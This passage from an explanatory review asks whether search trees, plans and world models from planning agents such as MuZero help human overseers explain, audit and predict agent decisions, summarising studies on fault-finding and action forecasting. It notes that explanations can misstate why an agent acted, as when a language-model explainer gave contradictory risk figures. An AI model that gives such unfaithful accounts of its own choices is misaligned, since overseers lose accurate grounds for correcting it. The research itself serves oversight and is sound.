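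Both columns of numbers are easy to misread. The average value covers everything the search tried after a move, including replies a sensible player would never choose. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe a tiny one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to another choice, between −3 and 2. Right is best because the player can then take the 2. But if the simulations after "right" are split evenly between the two options, its average is −0.5, and left looks better. The average for "right" improves only as the search chooses the 2 more often.

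Many visits to a move don't mean that the search rated it highly, either. Frankston and Howard also ran the search on two slot machines, which pay out with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search never stops trying the worse machine. Its share of the visits shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of simulations, so a long search may visit a move thousands of times even though it was never a serious candidate.

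### A move with a lower value can win

Suppose that a program is choosing between two moves. Move A has a value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.80. Move B has a value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.20. To keep the arithmetic simple, the values stay fixed however often the search visits the moves, and $c$ is 1.25. Running the selection rule gives these visit counts:

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
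|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 7 | A |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | A |
| 400 | 164 | 236 | B |
| 1,600 | 369 | 1,231 | B |

After 100 simulations, the selection score is $0.50 + 1.25 \times 0.80 \times 10/62$ for A and $0.60 + 1.25 \times 0.20 \times 10/40$ for B. Both come to about 0.66. Each new simulation goes to the move with the higher score, which keeps the two scores close. A has received more visits than B so far because its prior is larger. B overtakes A in visits at around 221 simulations.

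With 100 simulations, the program therefore plays A even though B had the higher value throughout. If an explanation system reported that the program had looked ahead and found A better, the report would be false. The program chose A because the network favoured it by four to one before the search began, and 100 simulations were too few for B's higher value to outweigh that preference. An overseer who believes the false report has no reason to step in, whereas one who knows the real reason might allow the search more time. The extra time could be very short. In Othello, Frankston and Howard's desktop computer needed 49 milliseconds for 128 simulations of standard MCTS and 200 milliseconds for 512.

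We can test this explanation as engineers test explanations of a predictive controller, by changing one input and solving the problem again. If both priors are 0.50 and everything else is unchanged, 100 simulations give 32 visits to A and 68 to B. The program then plays B, so the prior caused the original choice of A.

A log of the priors, values and visit counts is enough to explain this choice correctly. A reader who saw only the visit counts couldn't tell that the value estimates favored a different move, and one who saw only the values would think the move was a mistake. Even with the full log, a reader still couldn't explain the 0.80, which is as opaque as the −2 in the warehouse robot's table.

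The example is deliberately extreme. In a real search, the values change as the tree grows, and the prior and the values often favour the same move. When they do, the explanation "it looked ahead and A was better" identifies the right move but still omits part of the cause.

The choice of move is sometimes also partly random. When MuZero plays Atari games to gather training data, it samples each move with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. Early in training, a move with 39% of the visits has a 39% chance of being played. If the program plays B, the tree can show that B was a reasonable candidate, but the immediate reason for choosing it over A is a random number.

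### How the prior loses its grip

The selection rule began as a rule of thumb. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) worked out what it does in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They proved that the shares of visits approximate the solution $\bar\pi$ of this problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is any way of dividing 100% among the moves. The sum rewards giving large shares to moves with high values. $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares are from the prior, and $\lambda_N$ is the price of straying from it. The solution is

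$$\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N\,\frac{P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the shares add up to one. The search therefore computes a compromise between the values it found and the guess it started with.

The coefficient $\lambda_N$ is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$, so it halves when the number of simulations quadruples. In the example, it falls from 0.125 after 100 simulations to about 0.063 after 400, and the formula gives A 61% and then 41%, in line with the table. An explanation of an MCTS decision is incomplete without the number of simulations, because the same network, position and values can produce different moves on a fast computer and a slow one.

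Grill and colleagues also point out that visit counts lag behind the values. When the search finds a strong new line, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. If time runs out first, the program plays a different move from the one the evidence in its tree supports. They therefore suggest choosing moves with $\bar\pi$, which responds to new values immediately, and their version reliably beat the original.

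Frankston and Howard go further and use the formula throughout the tree. Their program allocates simulations in proportion to the network's prior, regardless of how well each move is doing, and afterwards computes its preferences from the values. This often makes it more than 40 times as fast for a single position, because the network can process positions in large batches. However, the visit counts at the root no longer show what the search found. An overseer who had learned to read AlphaZero's trees would look at this program's most visited move and see only the network's first guess.

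### How much does the search change?

The search tree contains a large part of the reason for an agent's moves if the search regularly overrules the network's prior and improves the agent's play. If the agent would play almost as well without searching, much of the reason probably lies in the network.

In the classic study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, box-pushing puzzles, simulated robots and Go on a small board, and switched off the search at different stages. On a scale where an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%, agents that searched during training but then played straight from the prior had a median score of 90.3%. Search during play helped strongly in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.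 Deep trees were often unnecessary in training, too. Agents that searched only two steps deep still learned to play reasonably well, even in Go.

More search can also hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual budget. They also tried a simpler search that expands every move and picks the one with the highest value. It performed very poorly, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it did substantially worse than following the prior without any search. They suggest that the value estimates were least reliable for moves with low prior probability, because the agent seldom plays them.

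In the earlier example, the program may be making the better choice when it plays A despite B's higher value, because B's 0.60 could easily be an error. It would still be false to say that A "looked better", and an overseer who relied on that explanation would trust the value estimates too much.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that more search helped more in board games than in video games. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its time per move increased to ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its prior policy.

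The network appears to have absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. The training method aims for this by teaching the network to imitate the visit counts from earlier searches. The prior of 0.80 for move A may therefore summarize many searches of similar positions, but nobody can read the lookahead from those searches in the current tree.

More recent work confirms that search can matter a great deal in board games. Muppidi and colleagues had their programs play small-board Go against versions of themselves with different search budgets. The average score, where 0.5 means an even match, rose from 0.314 with 16 simulations per move to 0.782 with 96. In the board game Hex, it rose from 0.340 with two simulations to 0.710 with 128. In these games, comparing possible futures clearly helps determine which moves the programs choose, so a saved search tree is worth reading.

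The same study also shows that a planner can easily become a mixture of planning and reacting. In fast versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game keeps running while the program computes. A small extra network selects whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. While a longer search runs in the background, the agent acts on the prior alone, so with a four-frame search, three of the four actions come from a reactive policy and the last comes from the tree. The Pac-Man agent becomes more reactive later in the game, while the Tetris agent plans more as the board fills up. An overseer would need a label on every action to know whether it came from a search tree.

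Results are more mixed for robots and other continuous movements, where planners usually compare a set of candidate action sequences instead of growing a tree. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added this kind of search to MR.Q, a strong learned policy. On a set of simulated walking and running tasks, MR.Q's score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of an older standard method. Its world model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, an agent that benefits from search on most of the tasks they compared, so an inaccurate model did not cause the drop. With more pessimistic value estimates, the searching agent scored 1.54. It also beat the original policy on two groups of tasks with humanoid robots, and fell slightly behind it on a fourth benchmark.

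Several studies from 2026 tested robots that generate multiple candidate plans and choose one by its predicted result. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), perfect choices would have succeeded in 59.4% of cases and random choices in 50.2%. Choosing by learned value succeeded in 51.6%, too close to random to count as an improvement. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) audited one setup of a robot policy called Cosmos Policy and found that the selector available in practice did worse than chance.

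The positive results are modest. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot attempted two tasks 20 times each, and planning raised its average success rate from 65.0% to 67.5%, or one extra success in 40 attempts. Further training of the policy added 7.5 points. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports a larger gain of 15% across five tasks. The gain was greatest where the original policy was weak, and additional training helped more than planning did.

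These robots show that a faithful explanation can be of little use. If the robot picks the plan with the highest score, "this plan had the highest score" truly explains the choice. But when such choices succeed no more often than random ones, the overseer can learn almost nothing from the scores about which plan will work.

These studies all measure how well agents perform, which is only indirect evidence of what caused their moves. A search could replace the prior's top move half the time without affecting the score, if the alternatives were equally good. A developer could measure the effect directly by counting how often the chosen move differs from the prior's top move, and that count would help an overseer more than the size of the tree.

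### Programs that explain the tree

Few people can read a raw tree with thousands of nodes, so researchers have built programs that answer questions about it. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) know of only a handful of approaches to explaining Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS). They credit Baier and Kaisers with proposing MCTS as a target for "explainable search", the study of how to explain search programs' choices, and with describing what explainable MCTS would involve. Another group sorted explanations of MCTS by the information they use and by how much of the tree they cover, such as one move, a move and its alternatives, or a sequence of moves. The group tested these explanations on the puzzle game SameGame.

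One approach is to translate questions into formal logic. An, Baier and colleagues (2024) used computation tree logic, a language for precise statements about branching futures. Suppose an agent has to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and a user asks whether moving down could have ended in a hole. The question becomes "is there a path below this move in the tree on which the agent eventually reaches a hole?", which a program can check by going through the branches.

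The main advantage of a checked answer is that it is correct for the saved tree. But "No path leads to a hole" covers only the paths in that tree, and MCTS leaves most possible futures unexplored. The answer also describes what lies below a move in the tree, whereas the program chose the move by its visit count, so the absence of holes may not have affected the choice.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object to the amount of manual work. In LogiEx, a system that combines this kind of logic with a language model, experts have to define the question types, logical templates and variables for each problem, and even a small change to the problem can mean redesigning them. Lu and colleagues give most of this work to a language model, Llama 3.3, which interprets the user's question and identifies the relevant part of the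 saved tree. If a separate check finds too little evidence in the tree, the planner runs more simulations from that part of it. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions they had written themselves about an agent on the frozen lake. The language model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases and the action in only 15. The check for sufficient evidence was right every time, but it consists of hand-written rules with a person involved. Lu and colleagues assessed the answers by looking for key pieces of evidence in the text, such as the action the agent had chosen. Only 15 of the 21 answers contained everything they were looking for. The number of answers that correctly mentioned the agent's action is 15 in the paper's text but 16 in its table, so about a quarter of the answers failed to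 correctly state the action they were supposed to explain. No users took part, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

The paper prints one answer in full, to the question of why the agent went left. According to the answer, "left" had the highest average value, at −0.733, and the agent rejected "down" because of its high risk of 34.1%. A few lines later, the answer puts the risk of "down" at 78.4% and that of "left" at 58.4%. If the 34.1% were correct, "down" would have been the safest of the three moves in the answer, and risk would have been a reason to choose it. The answer gives the number of visits only for "left", so a reader can't check whether the visit count or the average value decided the move. Lu and colleagues themselves criticise the answer for being long-winded and for leaving out some of the available actions without explanation.

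Extra simulations run to answer a user's question can show whether a decision was right, but not why the agent made it. Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't go up, and the original search had barely tried that move. If the new simulations show that going up is dangerous, an honest answer would not say that the agent avoided going up because of the danger, since the agent had no such evidence when it chose.

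Kowalski and colleagues base their explanations on extra information that common additions to MCTS collect. One addition records how well a move does on average, regardless of the position. Another records how well it does as a reply to a particular move. A third proves wins and losses by working back from positions where the game has ended. Their program uses fixed rules and templates to turn this information into text. It runs in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of any particular game. They evaluate it on six example positions, without testing it on people, and admit that the texts are repetitive and too technical.

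Still, the templates can include information missing from the printed answer about the frozen lake. In a position from Gomoku, a game of getting five in a row, the program played a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates. The explanation states that the move "was not chosen based on that metric" and refers to a different statistic. It also lists one alternative as better by 45.09 percentage points, which implies an estimated 100% chance of winning. The search had divided 4,671 simulations among 221 moves, with 1,111 going to the move it played, so the 100% estimate almost certainly came from a few lucky simulations, which the explanation omits. It also lists 89 moves as highly likely wins and then describes the position as balanced, which would confuse most readers.

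The clearest explanations come from proofs. In the board game Breakthrough, the program's explanation for one move was that it led to a proven win in two turns. The search had followed the possible replies to the end of the game, so the explanation did not need the move's average value or visit count. Anyone who knows the rules can check such a line on a board. Such proofs require an exact model of the game and an ending close enough for the search to reach.

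## Do people find more faults when they can see the search tree?

In software engineering, a *failure* is a wrong result that users can see, and a *fault* is the underlying error that produces it. People can notice any agent's failures by watching it act. A search tree might also help them notice faults, including ones that have not yet led to a bad decision. Researchers at Oregon State University have tested this in a series of studies, using a planner whose predictions people can read.

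*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 124 people watched a reactive agent play a simple strategy game. Some people saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars for the types of reward it expected, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions. Only the people who saw both explanations did significantly better than those who saw neither. The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model itself, so they then built an agent that did.

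### The game and the planner

The new agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that the researchers built with the engine of the video game StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and spend money on buildings there. Each building produces one soldier per round, which marches towards the enemy base and fights whatever it meets on the way. Of the three types of soldier, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

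The planner uses three neural networks. Its world model, called a transition model, predicts the situation 30 seconds later from both players' purchases. An action ranker quickly estimates how good each purchase is, and a value function estimates the chance of winning. The predicted states consist of quantities such as the health of each base and the number of soldiers in each part of a lane, so a person who knows the game can read them.

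Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, give the size of the search. A player may have tens of thousands of possible purchases, of which the ranker keeps 20 for the agent and 10 for its opponent. Combining them gives 200 possible states after one round. From each of those, the search considers five purchases for the agent and three for the opponent, which makes up to 3,000 states after two rounds. The value function scores these final states, and the planner computes

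$$\text{score}(a_1)=\min_{b_1}\,\max_{a_2}\,\min_{b_2}\; v(s_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agent's purchases, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the opponent's, $s_2$ is the state they lead to, and $v$ is the estimated chance of winning. The planner buys whatever has the highest score. This rule, called *minimax*, assumes that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent.

The tree explains this planner's choices more completely than AlphaZero's tree explains its moves, because this planner doesn't use visit counts to choose. A person could work out the choice by hand from the estimates at the ends of the branches. But the estimates themselves are opaque, and so is the ranker's decision to leave a purchase out of the tree. An overseer therefore can't tell why the agent didn't make a purchase that the ranker left out.

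### The same agent with and without its tree

Dodge and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a tree helps people, in two studies with students who had played strategy games but had not studied AI. In Study Two, 22 students watched a replay of a game that the planner won. The replay stopped at seven decisions, and the students had two minutes to look at an explanation of each. Eleven saw part of the search tree, with the predicted states and the opponent's predicted replies. The other 11 saw only the first step of the tree, which showed the agent's possible purchases and their values.

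Both groups watched the same agent make the same choices, so differences in what they noticed can't come from how the agent played. The shortened display stood in for the explanation a reactive agent could give. It was probably more informative than that explanation would be, since its values came from a search that a reactive agent would not have run.

The students answered questions about what had happened, why, and what they would change. The researchers discarded answers that showed no clear sign of using the explanation. They counted three kinds of statement in the remaining 50 answers, some of which contained more than one kind.

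| Kind of statement | Group with the tree | Group with action values only |
|---|---|---|
| Observation taken from the explanation | 23 | 7 |
| Inference about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Bug report | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

The group with the tree made more statements of every kind. According to the team's summary, ten of the 11 students with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it.

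The two groups' bug reports also differed in content. In all four reports from the group without the tree, students disagreed with the agent's strategy, for instance by asking why it had not spent all its money. Some students with the tree also disagreed with its strategy, but others challenged particular predictions. One wrote that "Prediction of marines was wrong". Another noticed that the agent was doing well in the bottom lane but still predicted a win in the top one. The students without the tree couldn't have made an objection like the one about marines, because their display contained no predicted states.

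This shows that people without AI training can use a tree to challenge individual predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that a tree makes them better at finding faults. People who see more information have more to comment on, so some of the difference between 48 and 20 would probably have appeared even if the students had learned nothing useful from the tree. The "bug report" category also included statements that the explanation was confusing. Nobody compared the reports with a list of known bugs, and Dodge and colleagues say that their task reveals "little to nothing" about whether the participants' understanding was accurate or useful.

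The sample is also too small for a reliable comparison, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. Even the gap between 10 of 11 students and 5 of 11 is inconclusive. If the display had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

Some of the objections may also have been mistaken. One student with the tree pointed out that the agent had fortified the bottom lane against an attack that came in the top lane. Minimax looks for the opponent's most damaging reply rather than the most likely one, so an attack in the other lane does not by itself show that the agent made an error. To judge this planner fairly, a reader has to know that its predictions of the opponent's purchases are worst cases, while its predictions of what happens after those purchases are meant to be accurate.

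### How people used the display

Most people also won't look at everything in a tree. Dodge and colleagues had usable screen recordings for 21 of the 22 students. Ten of them, five in each group, only moved around the display or zoomed in and out, and never opened another branch or added another purchase. So about half of the participants saw only the part of the tree that the designers had chosen to show at the start.

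The students who did explore often opened the futures of the second- and third-best purchases. Four filled the screen with several futures and then scanned up and down. Other people wanted information that the ranking had hidden. In Study One, a participant asked to see the purchase the agent ranked worst. In Study Two, several students wanted to know about purchases that would have used up all the money. The planner did not distinguish those purchases from others, so the display had no simple way to group them.

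Fifteen of the students also completed a standard workload questionnaire. Those with the tree reported less mental demand (a median of 11, against 14.5) and less effort (13 against 15.5), but more frustration (9 against 3). The lower mental demand is surprising, because the tree contains more information. Students who saw only the values may have had to work harder to imagine the reasons for them. With so few answers, though, one or two people could have shifted the medians considerably.

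The values at the ends of the branches puzzled people in both studies. One student who had the tree asked, "Where does the % come from?" In Study One, experienced players were particularly critical of the values because they saw purchases they thought were plainly better.

The tree also misled some participants in Study One. Eleven students used paper diagrams of the tree to assess a 22-round game, and several became confident that they had identified the agent's long-term plan. One said, "I feel certain that the friendly's trying to destroy the bottom nexus", meaning the enemy's base in the bottom lane. The tree could not have contained such a plan, because the search looked only two rounds (one minute) ahead in a game that can last 20 minutes.

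The student may still have been right about where the agent would attack. A planner that looks only two rounds ahead can keep attacking the same lane because each new search happens to favour it. But an overseer who believes the agent has a long-term plan may expect it to stick to that plan when the situation changes, and this planner has no mechanism for doing so.

### What its builders found

People who know the system well can learn more from a search tree. Lam, Lin and colleagues describe a case study in which three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent looked for faults together. They spent about four hours over several sessions, working from 13 games the agent had lost.

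The group had to learn which decisions to examine. Early rounds were unhelpful because nearly every purchase had a similar estimated chance of winning. The group had more success with decisions just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply, and with those where the estimates varied a lot between purchases.

People who examined the search tree found predictions that broke the rules of the game. Damage to a base is permanent, but the planner predicted that one of its bases would be almost destroyed in one round and healthier in the next. It also predicted that its opponent would have two immortals without owning a building that could produce them. In another tree, two of the agent's options involved purchases only in the top lane, yet the planner predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane.

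One of the faults could directly distort the agent's choice. The planner predicted that one of the agent's bases would have almost no health left, which should have ended the game in defeat. Instead, the search predicted another round, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from that impossible position. The search carried this chance back to the first purchase, so a losing line of play could rank above a better one. Someone who saw only the final score of that purchase could not have discovered this.

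The group also wrote a script to look for the health error in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, shortly before losing, the agent had expected a base to regain health. This shows that the error recurred, but not that it caused the defeats. The script did not examine games that the agent won, where the same error may have been just as common.

A later paper, *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), suggests that it could be. It examined one lost game that contained 103,520 predicted state transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained health, which violates one of the most basic rules of the game. The agent still wins 80–90% of its games against a range of reactive opponents, so the failure of its model to learn this rule isn't apparent from its win rate.

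The high win rate also suggests that many of these errors do little harm. In one example from the paper, a base's health rises from 1,991 points to 1,994, out of a maximum of 2,000, and an error that small would rarely change what the agent buys. The researchers could find out which errors matter by correcting a prediction, rerunning the search and checking whether the agent makes a different purchase, much as engineers do with a predictive controller. Neither paper reports such a test, so the two studies show that the tree exposes many faults in the model, but not how many of them affect decisions.

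The people in the 2021 case study had built the agent, an advantage few overseers will have. The 2022 study therefore included seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, they wrote rules that the agent's predictions should never break, and a program searched the trees for violations. Of their 126 rules, 98 were correct and 12 were usually true. The other 16 were based on misunderstandings of the game, so any violations of them would have been false alarms.

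Most of the students' rules were their own ideas rather than variations on the examples they were given, and some were of kinds the researchers had not thought of. One student pointed out that an agent whose base in the top lane has no health left should have no chance of winning there. The agent broke that rule. This suggests that newcomers can quickly recognise impossible predictions, but the study had no comparison group. The method also requires states that people can read. Lam and colleagues say it would not work on a planner like MuZero, whose states are lists of numbers with no built-in meaning.

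### A procedure for reading the tree

The Oregon State researchers came to think that people also needed a method for working through the tree. They adapted one from the US Army, which has used "after-action reviews" since the 1970s to discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and how to do better. They called their version After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI. All the students in Dodge and colleagues' two studies followed it, including those without the tree, so the studies could not measure how much the procedure helped.

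In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked 65 people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI to look for problems in a planner's search tree. Everyone watched the planner lose a game of Tug of War and examined its tree at two decisions. They all saw the same excerpt, which covered five of the 20 purchases the search had considered: the best two, the worst two and one from the middle.

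After each of the two decisions, the 33 people in the review group had to answer extra questions about why they thought the agent had made it and what they would change. Whenever they found a problem in the tree, they described it, suggested a cause and a correction, and could label it. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The 32 people in the comparison group described what the agent had done and reported problems in any order they liked.

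Unlike the earlier studies, this one had a list of correct answers. The excerpts contained ten bugs, five in the transition model and five in the value function. The researchers found all ten in the agent's real predictions but exaggerated nine because people in trial runs had rarely noticed them. In one bug, the agent had four marine-producing buildings in a lane and predicted it would have 21 marines there.

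| Measure | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that matched a bug) | 18% | 12% |

The review group did better on all three measures, and each difference was statistically significant. The paper's claim that the group was "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug is based on an odds ratio. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, and an odds ratio exaggerates the difference between two chances unless both are small. Measured by recall, the review group found about three times as many bugs.

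The comparison group's results matter just as much for the claim that planners are easier to understand, because access to the predictions was not enough for people to find most of the bugs. The group had a readable tree, knew the agent was going to lose and had been told to look for problems, but on average they found fewer than one of the ten bugs. None of them found the one bug that the researchers had left at its natural size.

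The experiment had no third group without a tree, so we can't tell how much the tree helped. Such a group could hardly have taken the same test, because the bugs were errors in predicted states and in the values attached to them. A different experiment could ask people with and without the tree to identify bad purchases or decide when to overrule the agent, which would be closer to an overseer's job.

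Precision was low in both groups, but the measure is strict. If a person reported the same bug three times, only one report counted as a success. Reports of real faults that were not among the ten would have counted as errors too. Still, an overseer who acted on every report would have spent most of their time on things the researchers did not count as bugs.

It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped. The review group answered more questions, worked through the tree more systematically, could label what they found and spent significantly more time on the task. Any of these might explain part of the improvement. People who labelled problems by type, such as "bad prediction", tended to score higher than people who used labels like "problem2". Labelling by type may have helped them recognise similar errors, or people who understood the tree better may have written better labels.

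Time is the biggest obstacle to using this procedure for live supervision. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions, whereas the agent makes a decision every 30 seconds. Khanna and colleagues think even the two-hour session was too short for people to find all the bugs. The researchers had also selected a small part of the tree that was certain to contain bugs, whereas an overseer would first have to work out which decisions to examine.

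*Why did my AI agent lose?* (2021) addresses this by extending the review to three levels, so that a person can go from a whole game to one decision and then to its explanation. It illustrates the approach with an example of someone using it, so we don't know how well other people would do. The evidence so far supports reading search trees to test an agent before deployment or to investigate a loss, but it doesn't show that a person could read one in time to stop a bad action.

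### Approval, trust and diagnosis

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than measuring whether it helps them find faults. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 82 people about its logic-based answers to questions about the search tree of a system that assigns passengers to vehicles. For example, an answer might be that the chosen vehicle would be late in about 10% of the simulated futures, with an average delay of 23 minutes.

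Participants rated these answers above two alternatives for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability. But the ratings measure how well people thought they understood the system, and a clear, confident answer can be rated highly even when it explains a poor assignment. To test whether people find faults, the researchers would have had to include some bad assignments and see whether people rejected them.

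Agents that don't search can also display their predictions. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), ten people compared six agents that played games similar to noughts and crosses. Each agent used a network to predict the chance of a win, loss or draw for every square, without looking ahead. Using displays of these predictions, the participants ranked the agents well overall but found it harder to tell apart agents of similar strength.

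In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues went further and used a world model to explain a reactive agent's failures to people with no expertise in AI. The agent was a version of DreamerV3, which does not plan when it acts. It had to make coffee in a simple video game, using a recipe with odd ingredients such as lava. They trained the agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that it would fail.

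To explain the failure, they trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order. It predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. If a user thinks the agent should have picked up the milk, the ordinary model predicts the result of doing so. The reverse model then produces an image of the situation that would have led to that result. The user can compare that image with the real kitchen and see what was different.

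Seventy people took part online. In four scenarios, they watched the agent fail and tried to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. All saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated images. The table shows how often they identified the right change.

| What the researchers changed | With generated images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
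| Removed an object that the agent didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object that it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object that it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object that it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The images clearly helped, and people who saw them took no longer than the others and reported a lower workload. Of these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that predicted states can help non-experts diagnose an agent's failure, because it had a comparison group and known correct answers.

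However, the task suited the images unusually well. The agent had only ever seen one arrangement of the kitchen, so an image of what it expected would tend to resemble the kitchen before the researchers changed it. People who received the images could therefore compare them with the changed kitchen, while the others had to work out from the agent's behaviour what was missing. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much. An agent trained in many kitchens would not have a single expected arrangement to show.

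The images also come from a reverse model that Singh and colleagues added to explain the agent, which chooses its actions without using that model. They could test whether the images are faithful by showing them to the agent and checking whether it then does what the user wanted. They instead evaluated the images with people, which shows that the images are useful but not whether they are faithful. Their results support using world models in explanations but provide little evidence about planning.

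People who saw the images also reported more trust, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios. If an explanation makes people more willing to rely on a failing agent, an overseer might step in too late. But at least one of the survey's statements concerned "the tool", which participants may have taken to mean the error reports rather than the agent, and they had good reason to trust reports that helped them find the cause. To find out which kind of trust had increased, researchers would need to ask people whether they would let the agent make the next cup of coffee, and then see how often they were right to do so.

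## Does access to the plan make the agent's next actions easier to predict?

An overseer who wants to forecast an agent's next few steps would naturally look at its plan, although the agent may soon replace that plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how well plans predict agents' actions and compared planners with other agents in the same game.

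### Four agents and a box-pushing puzzle

The game was Sokoban, in which a character pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small maze. The character can't pull boxes, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level impossible, and good play requires thinking ahead. Levels can also have more than one solution, so someone who knows how to solve a level still can't be sure which solution an agent will take.

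Chung and colleagues trained four agents for 25 million steps each. One of them, DRC, is an implicit planner, which plays better when it gets extra time to compute.

| Agent | Type | How it chooses an action | What the researchers took from its computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Planner | Monte Carlo tree search with 100 simulations | The most visited rollout |
| Thinker | Planner | A trained policy decides which futures to simulate, then acts | All the rollouts and a summary of the tree |
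| DRC | Implicit planner | A network processes the board several times before each action | The network's internal state after each round |
| IMPALA | Reactive policy | A network processes the board once | The activations of one late layer |

They then trained a separate neural network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do. They trained it on up to 50,000 recorded steps and tested it on 10,000 others. Its input always included the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. In some tests, it also included the information in the last column.

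The first task was to name the agent's next five actions, and a single mistake counted as failure. Someone guessing at random among four directions would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. For the second task, the researchers painted a random empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and the predictor had to say whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The tile represents events that people care about, such as a self-driving car running a red light.

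The predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% of the time with it. If its mistakes were independent, its accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, and plans from both agents also improved the predictor's tile predictions. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved its action predictions only moderately and did not improve its tile predictions.

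This is good evidence that plans help predict an agent's actions, because it compares forecasts of the same agent with and without its plan. MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan each time, but its actions were evidently close enough to the old plan for the forecast to work. At 87%, though, about one forecast in eight is wrong somewhere. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that would not have done anything unsafe.

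A neural network trained on thousands of examples read the plan, so the 87% is weak evidence of how well a person would do. The network could learn when MuZero tends to depart from its plan, and a person who takes the plan literally might do worse. In the Tug of War studies, people who read a search tree sometimes saw long-term intentions that the planner couldn't have had.

The planners also had an unusual advantage on the tile task. MuZero's usual world model doesn't reproduce what is visible on the board, so the researchers replaced it with the model from Thinker and added a training penalty for differences between the predicted board and the real one. The model therefore had to learn about the blue tile, even though the tile never affected the reward. Training didn't push DRC or IMPALA to do the same. The predictor did slightly better on the tile when it received activations from all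 of IMPALA's main blocks instead of only the last, probably because the earlier blocks still contained information about it.

The tile result therefore mostly reflects what the designers trained the model to retain. A planner whose model tracked only reward could have ignored the tile, as DRC and IMPALA apparently did.

### Running a reactive agent in a separate model

Chung and colleagues also tried a forecasting method that doesn't require the agent to plan. They trained a separate world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, but neither agent used this model to choose actions. They gave the agent's policy the current board, used the world model to predict the board that would follow the policy's action, and continued from each predicted board until they had simulated five steps. The predictor then received this simulated sequence in place of a plan.

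These forecasts of both the actions and the tile were better than those based on the planners' own plans. The separate model was so accurate that the agents behaved in it almost exactly as they did in the real game.

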